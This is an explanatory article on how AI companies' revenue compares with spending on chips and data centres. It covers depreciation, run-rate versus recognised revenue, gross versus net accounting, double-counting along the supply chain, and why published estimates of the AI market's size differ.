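# AI revenue compared with the money spent on models and data centres

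## How money moves through the AI industry, and the accounting terms needed

Generative AI is software that writes text and code, makes images and carries out tasks on request. The companies that develop it need large numbers of specialised chips in data centres to train the models (the underlying programs) and to run them each time a customer sends a request. Sales of this software have grown very fast since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Spending on chips and data centres has also grown fast, and investors and economists disagree about whether the sales justify it.

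Analysts reached very different conclusions in 2026. The research firm Exponential View estimated AI revenue outside China at $25 billion in the first quarter, against $21 billion of depreciation, the share of the equipment's cost assigned to that quarter. Revenue had exceeded depreciation for two quarters running, which *New data suggests AI investments are starting to pay off* presented as a sign that customers were beginning to cover the cost of the equipment. In September, two Stanford economists, Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, found that six of the largest data-centre owners had spent nearly $1 trillion more since 2024 than they had earned from AI, as Peck (2026) reported in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*. In October, the advisory firm Gartner forecast that data-centre owners would fall $4.9 trillion short of the revenue they need by 2030, according to Hong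 (2026) in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*.

All of these can be true at once because they count different costs. Exponential View compared one quarter's sales with one quarter's share of the cost. Bernstein and Cummings counted the spending itself, including the full price of equipment that will be used to earn revenue for years. Gartner added several years of future spending and a 12 percent return for the owners. Definitions of revenue vary just as much. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, collects figures for the size of the "AI market" in 2025 that range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion, and judges each one correct within its own scope. Whether revenue has caught up with spending therefore depends on which costs and whose revenue are counted.

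### From the customer to the chip maker

The money passes through several kinds of company. An application company sells a product that runs on AI models, usually another company's. A model lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains large models and sells access to them. The labs rent most of their computing from hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre owners, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Neoclouds are smaller firms, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Both buy the chips mostly from Nvidia.

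Suppose a programmer pays $100 to Cursor, which sells a coding assistant. Exponential View estimates that Cursor pays about $60 of this to a lab such as Anthropic or OpenAI for the use of its models, and that the lab pays about $30 to a cloud company for computing. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* summarises these estimates. The table compares them with Exponential View's estimate for all customers in the first quarter of 2026, reported in DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*.

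| Company | Receives from the $100 | Passes on | Keeps | Keeps, all customers, Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $60 | $40 | $2.5 billion |
| Model lab | $60 | $30 | $30 | $5 billion |
| Data-centre owner | $30 | – | $30 | $22.5 billion |

The amounts in the "keeps" columns are not profit, since each company still has to pay its staff and other bills out of them. Adding up the "receives" column would overstate the size of the industry, because the total is $190 and the programmer spent only $100.

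Across the industry, data-centre owners keep about three quarters of the $30 billion total, a much larger share than in the Cursor example. One reason is that labs rent far more computing than they need to serve their customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Azeem Azhar, the founder of Exponential View, explained in Excess Returns' *Azeem Azhar on Where AI Value Will Accrue* that Exponential View's total includes what labs pay for training capacity. Some companies also rent chips to run their own models without going through an outside lab; Azhar gives the voice-software firm ElevenLabs as an example.

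The split is a rough estimate. Business Engineer's account of the same research puts the data-centre owners' share for the same quarter at 82 percent, not 75. Hyperscalers do not report their AI sales consistently, so Exponential View has to build its own financial models of those businesses.

When a programmer pays Cursor, the money that reaches the lab and the cloud company pays for computing supplied at about the same time. But the cloud company bought its chips earlier, in one large purchase, and hopes to recover the price from years of rent. Nvidia's sales therefore follow its customers' expectations of future demand more closely than current spending on AI. In the first quarter of 2026, by DeLong's account, buyers paid Nvidia $81.6 billion and other chip designers about $15 billion, roughly three times what customers paid for AI products. The designers in turn paid about $22 billion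 to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips. Azhar leaves chip sales out of Exponential View's revenue total because they are a capital expense. Including them would also count the same money twice, since customers' rent eventually covers the chips.

### Who spends and who sells

Hyperscalers do most of the buying. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) lists five of them, the four above and Oracle, as the largest owners of Nvidia computing power, and notes that Nvidia's top four or five customers have supplied about half of its data-centre revenue. Hyperscalers supplied a similar share, $60.1 billion of $107.6 billion, in the quarter that Nvidia reported in November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The rest came from AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses.

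Labs and application companies make most of the sales to end customers but own very little of the equipment. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent only $482 million on property and equipment. By the end of June, it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) notes that the leased capacity sits on other companies' balance sheets, and that Anthropic's promise to pay allows those companies to finance it.

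AI revenue and the spending on models and data centres come from different sets of accounts. Amazon records a chip as a purchase that lasts for years, while Anthropic records a rental bill for the same chip. A dollar from an end customer also has to cover the costs and profits of one or two other companies before any of it goes towards the cost of the chip. Hong reports Gartner's estimate that no more than 30 percent of the revenue from AI software, services and consumer products will be booked against the underlying capital investment.

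Some companies work in several parts of the industry, and the overlap is growing. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells applications. Microsoft rents computing to OpenAI and also offers customers its own models and those of OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly to the public, so it is both a lab and an application company. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) described in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. If the labs own more capacity, more capital spending will appear in their accounts.

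### One server, five years

In a made-up example, a firm buys a server for $100, expects it to last five years, and rents it out for $40 a year. Electricity, repairs and staff cost $10 a year.

Revenue is what the firm earns from its customers in a period, here $40 a year. Operating cost is what it spends on running the business in the same period, here $10. The $100 is capital spending (capex), which is money spent on an asset that lasts for years. Accountants spread the $100 over the server's useful life, the number of years the firm expects to use it, rather than charging it all to the first year. Each year's share is depreciation, here $20. Operating profit is revenue minus operating cost and depreciation. Cash flow is the money that comes in minus the money that goes out, counted when it moves.

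| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | All five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40 | $40 | $200 |
| Operating cost | $10 | $10 | $50 |
| Depreciation | $20 | $20 | $100 |
| Operating profit | $10 | $10 | $50 |
| Capital spending | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Cash flow | −$70 | $30 | $50 |

(Companies usually include depreciation in their total operating expenses. The table keeps it apart to make the arithmetic visible.)

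Over five years, the firm's total profit equals its total cash flow, but in the first year it reports a profit of $10 while its bank balance falls by $70.

The server returns $50 more than the firm puts into it over five years, but the first year's revenue is only 40 percent of the first year's capital spending. That ratio makes the firm look unable to cover half its costs because it compares one year's income, $40, with the $100 spent on a server that produces income for five years. It is like comparing a year's rent on a house with the price of the house.

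Growth prolongs this distortion, so the ratio of revenue to capital spending mostly measures how fast the firm is expanding. Suppose the firm buys one server in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. In the third year it rents out seven servers, collects $280 and makes an operating profit of $70. But it has spent $400 on new servers that year, so revenue covers only 70 percent of capital spending and cash flow is −$190. If it buys nothing in the fourth year, it will have $280 of revenue and no capital spending, although the servers are no better than before.

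Hyperscalers are in the same position as the firm in its third year, on a far larger scale. *AI狂潮推高美股盈利*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites analysts' forecasts that five of them will have about $760 billion of capital spending in 2026 but only $211 billion of depreciation and amortisation (the same kind of charge for assets such as patents). The analysts expected the five companies' combined net profit to rise by 25 percent while their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 91 percent. Chips in an unfinished building don't add to depreciation yet, but Nvidia records the full sale at once, so for a few years both the buyer's and the seller's profits look strong.

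The measures in a lab's accounts can differ even more. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains the net loss as a revaluation. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and the recorded value of that debt rose as its shares rose in value. The net loss was more than a hundred times the operating loss, so a figure for Anthropic's "loss" can mislead if it doesn't specify which one it is.

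### Three comparisons that avoid the mistake

Comparing revenue with depreciation shows whether a year's income covers that year's share of the equipment's cost. The invented server's $40 of revenue easily covers its $20 of depreciation. A rent of $25 would also cover it, but the firm would lose $5 a year after paying for electricity and staff. Revenue has to cover those costs as well as depreciation before the owner makes money.

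Reported profit also depends on the useful life that the owner chooses. If the server turns out to be worthless after three years, the firm will have reported $30 of profit by then and must write off the remaining $40, for an overall loss of $10. The companies depreciate AI chips over six years, according to Business Engineer, while Bernstein and Cummings think the chips lose their value after around five.

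Required revenue is the amount needed from end customers to recover the spending at a chosen margin or return. If the invented firm wants to keep half of its sales after paying for the server, it needs $200 over the server's life, which is what a rent of $40 brings in. In *AI's $600B Question* (Sequoia Capital, 2024), the investor David Cahn applied this idea to the whole industry. Cahn took Nvidia's yearly sales, doubled them to allow for buildings, power and other costs, and doubled them again to leave a 50 percent margin for the companies that use the chips. By July 2026 the figure had reached $1.5 trillion, according to Cahn (2026), *AI's $1.5T Question*. Cahn describes this as the lifetime revenue that one year of capital spending requires, so comparing it with a single year's AI sales would be misleading.

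The remaining comparison is between a lab's revenue and its own costs, most of which are rent for computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue and $17.5 billion of operating expenses, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It therefore made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. OpenAI was much further from covering its costs in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. That is more than OpenAI received from all its customers, so part of what Microsoft earned from OpenAI that year came from OpenAI's investors.

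## What a single company's revenue figure measures

In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's yearly revenue could correctly be given as $81 billion (October's sales scaled up to a full year), $68 billion (third-quarter revenue multiplied by four), $35 billion (the twelve months to September) or $4.6 billion (calendar 2025). Which figure is used can change how AI revenue compares with AI spending. Analysts also have to decide whether to include the money that a reseller keeps. Excluding it took $20 billion off OpenAI's reported revenue in a single day in October.

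### Three ways to measure a year of sales

Recognised revenue is the amount a company records in its accounts for goods or services delivered during a period, regardless of when the customer pays. If a customer pays $240 in January for a year's subscription, the seller records $20 each month. If a customer pays by usage, the seller records the charge when the customer uses the service. Anthropic earned 79 percent of its revenue from usage charges and 21 percent from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

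Anthropic's quarterly accounts became public because it was preparing to sell shares, which in the United States requires first filing a registration document called an S-1. Anthropic added its third-quarter results on 2 November, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the company recognised $16.956 billion in revenue that quarter, and that auditors had not yet checked the figure.

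The table shows that quarter and the three before it. Sacra gives $4.585 billion for all of 2025 and $2.545 billion for the first nine months, which leaves $2.040 billion for the fourth quarter. The last column is trailing-twelve-month revenue, the sum of the latest four quarters.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Quarter multiplied by four | Trailing twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
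| Q4 2025 | $2.040 billion | 48% | $8.2 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | 132% | $18.9 billion | about $9 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | 144% | $46.2 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | 47% | $67.8 billion | $35.3 billion |

Revenue depends on prices as well as on how much customers use. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater usage must have added about $6 billion.

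Run rate takes a recent short period and scales it up to a year. Anthropic's formula first appeared in May 2026 in a Reuters Breakingviews column, which cited an unnamed source and which Willison (2026) quoted. Anthropic set out the same method in a second amendment to its S-1 on 10 November, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*:

Run rate = 13 × (usage charges over the last 28 days) + 12 × (one month's subscription charges)

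Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, almost a year. A 28-day period also contains four of each day of the week, whereas some calendar months have an extra weekend.

Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion on 31 October, and Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion a month earlier. Because the formula multiplies recent revenue by 12 or 13, the $10 billion increase corresponds to roughly $800 million more revenue in the latest four weeks than in the four weeks to the end of September. If a customer spends an extra $100 million in one 28-day period and never repeats it, recognised revenue rises by $100 million, while run rate rises by $1.3 billion until that period drops out of the calculation.

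Anthropic attaches several cautions to its run-rate figure. Run rate is neither accounting revenue nor a forecast, and it rests on internal data that no outside party has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Holidays can distort it, and it can include payments from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers in breach of its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The same share of an $81 billion run rate would be $4 billion to $6 billion.

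### Why run rate and recognised revenue diverge

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion, nearly twice the $4.585 billion in revenue it recognised for that year. Both figures can be accurate because the company was selling far more in December than in January.

Let m be a company's sales in the latest month, and suppose that sales have grown at a steady rate g each month. Sales one month earlier were m/(1+g), two months earlier m/(1+g)², and so on. Then:

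- Run rate = 12 × m
- Trailing twelve months = m × [1 + 1/(1+g) + 1/(1+g)² + … + 1/(1+g)¹¹]

If sales are flat, each of the twelve terms in the bracket equals 1, so the bracket equals 12 and the twelve-month sum equals the run rate. If sales are growing, every term after the first is less than 1, so the twelve-month sum is smaller than the run rate. The faster the growth, the bigger the difference.

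| Monthly growth | Growth in monthly sales over a year | Latest quarter × 4, as a share of run rate | Trailing twelve months, as a share of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | falls by 46% | 105% | 135% |
| 0% | none | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 1.8 times | 95% | 78% |
| 10% | 3.1 times | 91% | 62% |
| 20% | 8.9 times | 84% | 44% |

Anthropic's figures fit this arithmetic fairly well. Its run rate rose from $1 billion in December 2024 to $9 billion at the end of 2025 (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Ninefold growth in a year is about 20 percent a month, for which the bottom row of the table gives recognised revenue of about $4 billion. The actual figure was somewhat higher, at least partly because more of the year's sales came early than steady growth would imply. Run rate had already reached $4 billion in July (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially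 for an IPO*), when steady growth would have put it between $3 billion and $3.6 billion.

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was growing more slowly, and its quarterly revenue multiplied by four had moved closer to its run rate. The run rate rose between 4 and 5 percent a month, from $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September. According to the table, at 5 percent monthly growth, four times the quarter's revenue should be 95 percent of the final run rate, or $67.7 billion. The actual figure was $67.8 billion. The run rate then jumped 14 percent in October, which widened the gap again.

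The twelve-month figure was only half of the run rate in September, because it included the much smaller sales of late 2025. If a company with Anthropic's sales had spent $50 billion over the twelve months to September, its run rate of $71 billion would make it seem able to cover that easily, but it would have taken in only $35 billion. Comparing that $35 billion of past revenue with spending planned for next year would be the opposite mistake. Since costs have been growing too, the safest comparison uses revenue and costs from the same quarter.

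A run rate is also a poor forecast. Anthropic's run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 was far too low as a guide to 2026, when the company recognised $33.2 billion in nine months. If sales had shrunk, it would have been too high. As the top row of the table shows, the twelve-month total stays above the run rate for a while when sales fall, so it is slow to reveal a downturn. Ehsan points out that revenue from usage can fall as quickly as it rose, and Anthropic warned investors that its run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply.

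### Gross and net revenue

Run rate and recognised revenue cover different periods. A revenue figure can also be gross or net. Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company they already use, such as Amazon or Microsoft. The customer pays the cloud company, which keeps part of the money and passes the rest to the lab. Gross revenue counts everything the customer pays, and net revenue counts only the lab's share.

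US accounting rules limit a seller's choice over how much of a sale to count as revenue. A company must decide whether it is the principal or an agent. The principal controls the service before the customer receives it, and records the full price as revenue. An agent arranges for someone else to provide the service, and records only its fee or commission. Accountants look at who is responsible for delivering the service, who sets the price, and who would bear the loss if bought-in stock or capacity went unsold. A hotel that sells a room for $200 is normally the principal and records $200. A booking website that earns $30 for arranging the stay is normally an agent and records $30.

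When a cloud company sells a lab's model, it is less obvious how much of the customer's payment counts as the lab's revenue. The lab built the model, but the cloud company may run it on its own servers and bill and deal with the customer. Patience explains that Anthropic regards itself as the main provider and the cloud companies as distribution channels, so it records the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. OpenAI regards Microsoft as the main provider when a customer buys OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In Patience's example, OpenAI records about 20 cents when a customer spends $1 this way.

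Patience considers both positions defensible, though the transactions are economically similar. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna attributes the difference to how each company sees its role, including who controls the relationship with the customer.

Whether a lab counts a cloud company's share of sales as revenue doesn't affect the lab's profit. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $30, and the lab's other costs are $50, the lab makes $20 whether it reports revenue of $100 or $70.

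| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $70 |
| Cloud company's share, recorded as a cost | $30 | – |
| Other costs | $50 | $50 |
| Profit | $20 | $20 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 20% | 29% |

The lab has the same $20 either way, but it looks larger on the gross basis and more profitable on the net basis. Gross revenue also grows faster than net revenue if a rising share of customers buy through cloud companies, even though the underlying sales are the same.

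Patience advised investors to work from net revenue, and expected the gap between Anthropic's run rate and its audited accounts to be one of the most discussed parts of the S-1. The accounts later showed a gap of about 5 percent in the third quarter, which growth alone can explain. This suggests that Anthropic calculates both figures on the same gross basis.

Gross revenue is closer to what end customers spend on a lab's models, while net revenue is closer to what the lab has available to pay for staff and computing. Gross revenue can also be used to work out what the lab has available, as long as the costs include the cloud companies' share. Comparing one lab's gross revenue with another's net revenue isn't useful for either purpose, because only the gross figure includes that share.

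### How OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. On 8 October, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors the figure was approaching $50 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). An unnamed source gave Reuters the same figure for September (KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*).

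The $70 billion and $50 billion figures differed because they used different accounting methods, not because OpenAI's sales had collapsed. According to Mills, investors wanted a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's, and the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, including the full amount that customers paid through partners. The $50 billion was on OpenAI's usual net basis. Wheatley's source gave the same explanation, though for an earlier figure of $68 billion.

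It is less clear who made the adjustment. 鲍's Wallstreetcn article *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差* attributes the calculation to OpenAI's investors, while the Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes the earlier figure to OpenAI itself. OpenAI declined to comment, and as a private company it doesn't have to publish regular accounts. The figure reached the public without the label "gross", and readers took it for the same kind of figure OpenAI had given before.

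The two figures allow a rough estimate of how much OpenAI sells through partners. If OpenAI keeps 20 percent of those sales, as in Patience's example, then a $20 billion difference implies partner sales of about $25 billion a year. OpenAI would keep $5 billion of that and earn the other $45 billion of its net revenue directly. 鲍 instead describes the net figure as leaving out partner sales altogether, which would put them at about $20 billion. Both estimates rely on rounded numbers from unnamed sources.

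OpenAI's latest documents also lowered its run rate for the end of July to about $30 billion, from the $40 billion reported in the press, according to 鲍. OpenAI told investors at the same time that revenue had grown by 77 percent. Wheatley describes this as growth in run rate during the third quarter, and 鲍 as growth on the previous year. Wheatley's version fits the other figures better, because a 77 percent rise that ends near $50 billion must start at about $28 billion, just below the July figure. OpenAI's run rate therefore grew very fast even with the lower July figure, mostly in August and September.

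Investors still reacted badly. The Nasdaq share index fell 1.25 percent on 8 October, its worst day since mid-August. Oracle, which has large contracts to supply OpenAI with computing, fell 5.5 percent, CoreWeave 8 percent and Nvidia 2.9 percent. If the $70 billion was right as a gross figure, end customers were still spending that much on OpenAI's models, so the correction was not evidence of weaker demand. But it did show that less of the money reached OpenAI, which has to pay its suppliers out of what it keeps, so their shareholders had reason to worry.

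The correction also changed the comparison between the two largest labs. The table uses their run rates for the end of September.

| | As each company usually reports it | Both gross |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $71 billion (gross) | $71 billion |
| OpenAI | about $50 billion (net) | about $70 billion |
| Sum | about $121 billion | about $141 billion |

Anthropic's revenue was about 40 percent larger than OpenAI's on the companies' own figures, but the two were almost equal when both were measured gross. The first column's total of $121 billion combines gross and net revenue, since it includes the cloud companies' share of Anthropic's sales but not their share of OpenAI's. Calculating a net total would require Anthropic's sales through each cloud company and the share each one keeps.

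Adding revenue figures from different months causes a similar error. OpenAI's September figure plus Anthropic's October figure of $81 billion gives $131 billion, but $10 billion of that is Anthropic's growth in the extra month.

### Contracts for future sales

Some companies also publish the value of what they have signed contracts to deliver but have not yet delivered, which accountants call remaining performance obligations.

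Suppose a bank signs a contract in January to pay a lab $36 million for three years of service. The lab records no revenue on signing, but its remaining performance obligations rise by $36 million. By the end of January, it has delivered one month of service, so it has recognised $1 million of revenue and has $35 million of obligations remaining. If the bank pays the full $36 million in advance, the lab has the cash but still only $1 million of revenue. It records the other $35 million as a liability because it owes the bank 35 more months of service.

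Contracted sales are not revenue, and adding them to revenue would count the same money twice, once when the customer signs and again when the seller delivers. Contracts also cover periods of different lengths, so a $36 million contract could mean $36 million of sales next year or $3.6 million a year for a decade.

Anthropic had $13.8 billion of remaining performance obligations at the end of September, up from $10.8 billion at the end of June, according to Sacra. That equals about eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace. Before the S-1 came out, an expert interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* had listed the amount of usage under contract among the facts that investors still lacked. Anthropic turned out to have little of it compared with its sales. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use and, as Kahn emphasises, can leave at any time.

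A low figure for outstanding contracts means that Anthropic's future revenue depends mostly on customers choosing to keep buying, while its own bills are much more certain. According to EconoTimes, it had promised to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September, about five times the value of all its customers' outstanding contracts. The low figure doesn't prove that customers will leave. Accounting rules allow companies to omit contracts of a year or less and some usage-based fees, so the total can exclude much business that is likely to continue. Anthropic's revenue has also grown much faster than one would have expected from its contracts alone.

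Those promises are future sales for other companies. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for hosting, according to Sacra. A contract like this can make a cloud company's future revenue look secure, but Anthropic still has to get the money from its customers or investors.

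## Estimating the revenue of the whole industry without counting money twice

Adding up every AI company's revenue overstates what the industry earns, because the companies buy from each other. The programmer's $100 payment to Cursor, for example, produced $190 of sales as it passed through a lab and a cloud company.

The size of the error depends on how many companies handle the money, which is unrelated to demand. Suppose the cloud company is short of chips and rents some from a neocloud for $20. Total sales rise to $210, although the programmer still pays $100. If the lab then buys Cursor, Cursor's $60 payment to the lab becomes an internal transfer and total sales fall to $150. Real chains can be this long. When Dubach counted AI revenue in May 2026, CoreWeave got 67 percent of its revenue from Microsoft, which resold the capacity to its own customers.

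An analyst can avoid the problem by counting only what final customers pay, or by adding up each company's value added, which is its sales minus its payments to other AI companies. Cursor adds $40, the lab $30 and the cloud company $30, so the total is $100 again. Exponential View uses value added, which also shows how much of the money each company keeps.

Both methods need figures that companies rarely publish, such as how much of a cloud company's AI revenue comes from labs or from reselling their models. Dubach subtracts $11 billion for the overlap between Microsoft and OpenAI, and $7 billion for the overlap between Anthropic and the clouds of Amazon and Google. The $7 billion is Dubach's own assumption.

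### Exponential View's estimate

For its June 2026 study, Exponential View collected revenue figures for more than 1,000 companies. Its sources included company filings, executives' statements, press reports and disclosures by cloud companies, according to Bloomberg News' *AI sales start to justify data-center spending boom, report says* (2026). The AI Daily Brief's *How Big Is the AI Economy?* (2026) reports that the researchers gave each figure a confidence rating and more weight to more reliable sources. They then estimated how much of its revenue each company passed on to its suppliers.

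As a check, they worked out how much AI the industry could plausibly be selling, given the number of chips companies had bought, the power available to their data centres and the efficiency of their models. They also compared their estimates with company figures that leaked later. Azhar told Excess Returns that the work was not an audit.

The study put revenue outside China at $110 billion for the twelve months to June 2026, and the June run rate at $175 billion. The ratio between the two figures depends on how fast revenue is growing. CFA UK's *The State of the AI Economy*, a forum post that summarises the study, puts growth at around 35 percent a quarter for more than a year. At that pace, the run rate should be 1.63 times the twelve-month total. The actual ratio is 1.59, which implies growth of about 33 percent a quarter. Azhar's statement that revenue tripled between the first quarters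 of 2025 and 2026 gives almost the same rate, 32 percent.

The figures are therefore consistent with each other, and June was not an unusually good month that inflated the run rate. But the growth rate comes from the same model as the totals, so the check can't show whether the whole series is too high or too low.

Press accounts also disagree about the first quarter of 2026. Bloomberg News put AI sales outside China at $25 billion, while DeLong gave $30 billion. The table shows the full-year total each figure would imply if sales grew 35 percent a quarter.

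| First-quarter revenue | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Twelve months | June run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $13.7 billion | $18.5 billion | $25 billion | $33.8 billion | $91 billion | $149 billion |
| $30 billion | $16.5 billion | $22.2 billion | $30 billion | $40.5 billion | $109 billion | $178 billion |
| Published by Exponential View | | | | | $110 billion | $175 billion |

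Only $30 billion fits the published totals. Leaving out China can't explain the lower figure of $25 billion, because the $110 billion leaves out China too. The $25 billion is most likely the data-centre owners' part of the $30 billion, since Business Engineer puts their share at 82 percent, or $24.6 billion. Bloomberg News also wrote that depreciation of $21 billion took more than two thirds of revenue. That description fits revenue of $30 billion better than $25 billion, because $21 billion is 70 percent of the first and 84 percent of the second.

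### How the total divides between companies

In DeLong's figures, data-centre owners get 75 percent of the $30 billion and labs get 17 percent. Business Engineer gives different percentages and shows how the split has changed over two years.

| | Q1 2024 | Q1 2026 | Q1 2026 in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application companies | 3% | 7% | $2.1 billion |
| Model labs | 8% | 11% | $3.3 billion |
| Data-centre owners | 89% | 82% | $24.6 billion |

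Azhar also gave 11 percent for the labs, so Business Engineer's version is probably closer to the study. The data-centre owners' share has been falling. Azhar considers this normal for a new technology, because hardware suppliers tend to earn the most early on and application companies later.

Anthropic's accounts, which became public after the study, suggest that the labs kept more than this. Anthropic recognised $4.7 billion of revenue in the first quarter, and over the first half of the year it spent only about 15 percent of its revenue on serving customers. At that rate it would have kept about $4 billion in the first quarter, before subtracting the cloud companies' commissions, while the table shows only $3.3 billion for all labs together. Exponential View may have underestimated the labs' margins or subtracted some of their training costs.

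Training is the hardest part of the calculation. Suppose the lab in the Cursor example also rents $50 of computing to train its next model. It pays with the $30 it has left from Cursor's payment and $20 from investors. The cloud company now receives $80 in total.

| | Subtract all the lab's computing | Subtract only the computing that serves customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | $40 | $40 |
| Lab | −$20 | $30 |
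| Cloud company | $80 | $80 |
| Total | $100 | $150 |

If the analyst subtracts all the lab's spending on computing, the total equals what the programmer paid. An analyst who reports $150 is treating the lab as a customer too, one that buys computing now to own a better model later. This is a reasonable way to measure the cloud companies' business, but $30 of the extra $50 is the programmer's money counted again, and the other $20 came from investors.

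Because the $110 billion includes the labs' spending on training capacity, part of it probably came from investors rather than from people who use AI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research and future models, equal to about a seventh of the roughly $70 billion in revenue that Exponential View's figures imply for the whole industry.

For a rough comparison, the news site The Information counted sales to customers and found that 34 AI start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had annualised revenue of nearly $80 billion in June, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. That total is less than half of Exponential View's $175 billion, even though it counts Cursor's payments to the labs twice. The other $95 billion or more must come from the AI businesses of large companies such as Google and Microsoft, and from the rent labs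 pay for training. The split matters because only the large companies' sales reflect demand from people who use AI.

### Market sizes from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion

At a growth rate of 35 percent a quarter, Exponential View's figures imply about $60 billion of revenue for calendar 2025. The CFA UK post describes the $110 billion as revenue for 2025, which is nearly twice as much. Other published figures for the size of the AI market differ by much more.

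| Estimate for 2025 | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | US businesses' spending on generative AI |
| Exponential View (implied) | about $60 billion | Business and consumer spending on generative AI outside China, and labs' rent for training |
| Dubach, "audit-grade" | $63.2–72.5 billion | AI revenue worldwide that companies disclosed in filings or on earnings calls |
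| Dubach, all sources | $100–135 billion | The same, plus estimates and private companies' claims |
| IDC | $307 billion | AI hardware, software and services for businesses |
| S&P Global | $337 billion | AI infrastructure |
| Gartner | $1,478 billion | All AI spending, including the full price of devices with AI features |

In November 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 technology decision-makers at US businesses and asked which items in their budgets they regarded as generative AI. The survey therefore missed consumers, other countries and any AI that buyers did not recognise as such.

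At the other end of the range, Gartner counts $389 billion of devices, $298 billion of software, $283 billion of services, $268 billion of servers and $242 billion of other spending. A $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200 to the total, although John Lovelock, a Gartner analyst, acknowledges that buyers don't choose the device for its AI. Gartner also probably counts some money twice. If a cloud company buys a server and recovers the price from customers who use AI software on it, the total includes both the server and the software.

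The research firm IDC leaves consumer devices out of its total but includes installation and consulting. Dubach estimates that $60 billion to $80 billion of that total goes to consultants rather than software companies.

S&P Global (2026) used interviews with 163 suppliers to add up sales of AI infrastructure, which came to $337 billion. It attributes much of that total to investment by model builders, hyperscalers and neoclouds. Treating the whole total as AI revenue would therefore count money the industry spent on data centres as income from them.

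Dubach tried to explain the differences step by step, and also built a separate estimate from the disclosures of 68 companies, 42 public and 26 private, grading the evidence for each company's AI revenue.

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | Figures for a business segment in a US securities filing |
| B | A dollar amount that an executive gives on an earnings call |
| C | A mention of AI revenue without an amount |
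| D | A press release, or journalism with named sources |
| E | Remarks by a chief executive or founder |
| F | A company's own classification, or an outside estimate |

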